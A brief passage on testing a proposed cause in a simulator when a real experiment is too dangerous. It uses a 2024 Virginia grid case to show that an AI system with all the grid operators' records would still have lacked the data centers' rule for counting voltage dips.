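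When an experiment is too dangerous, operators can test the proposed cause in a simulator. The result depends on whether the simulator includes the relevant connections and rules. In Virginia in 2024, an AI system with access to all the grid operators' records would still have lacked the data centers' rule for counting voltage dips.
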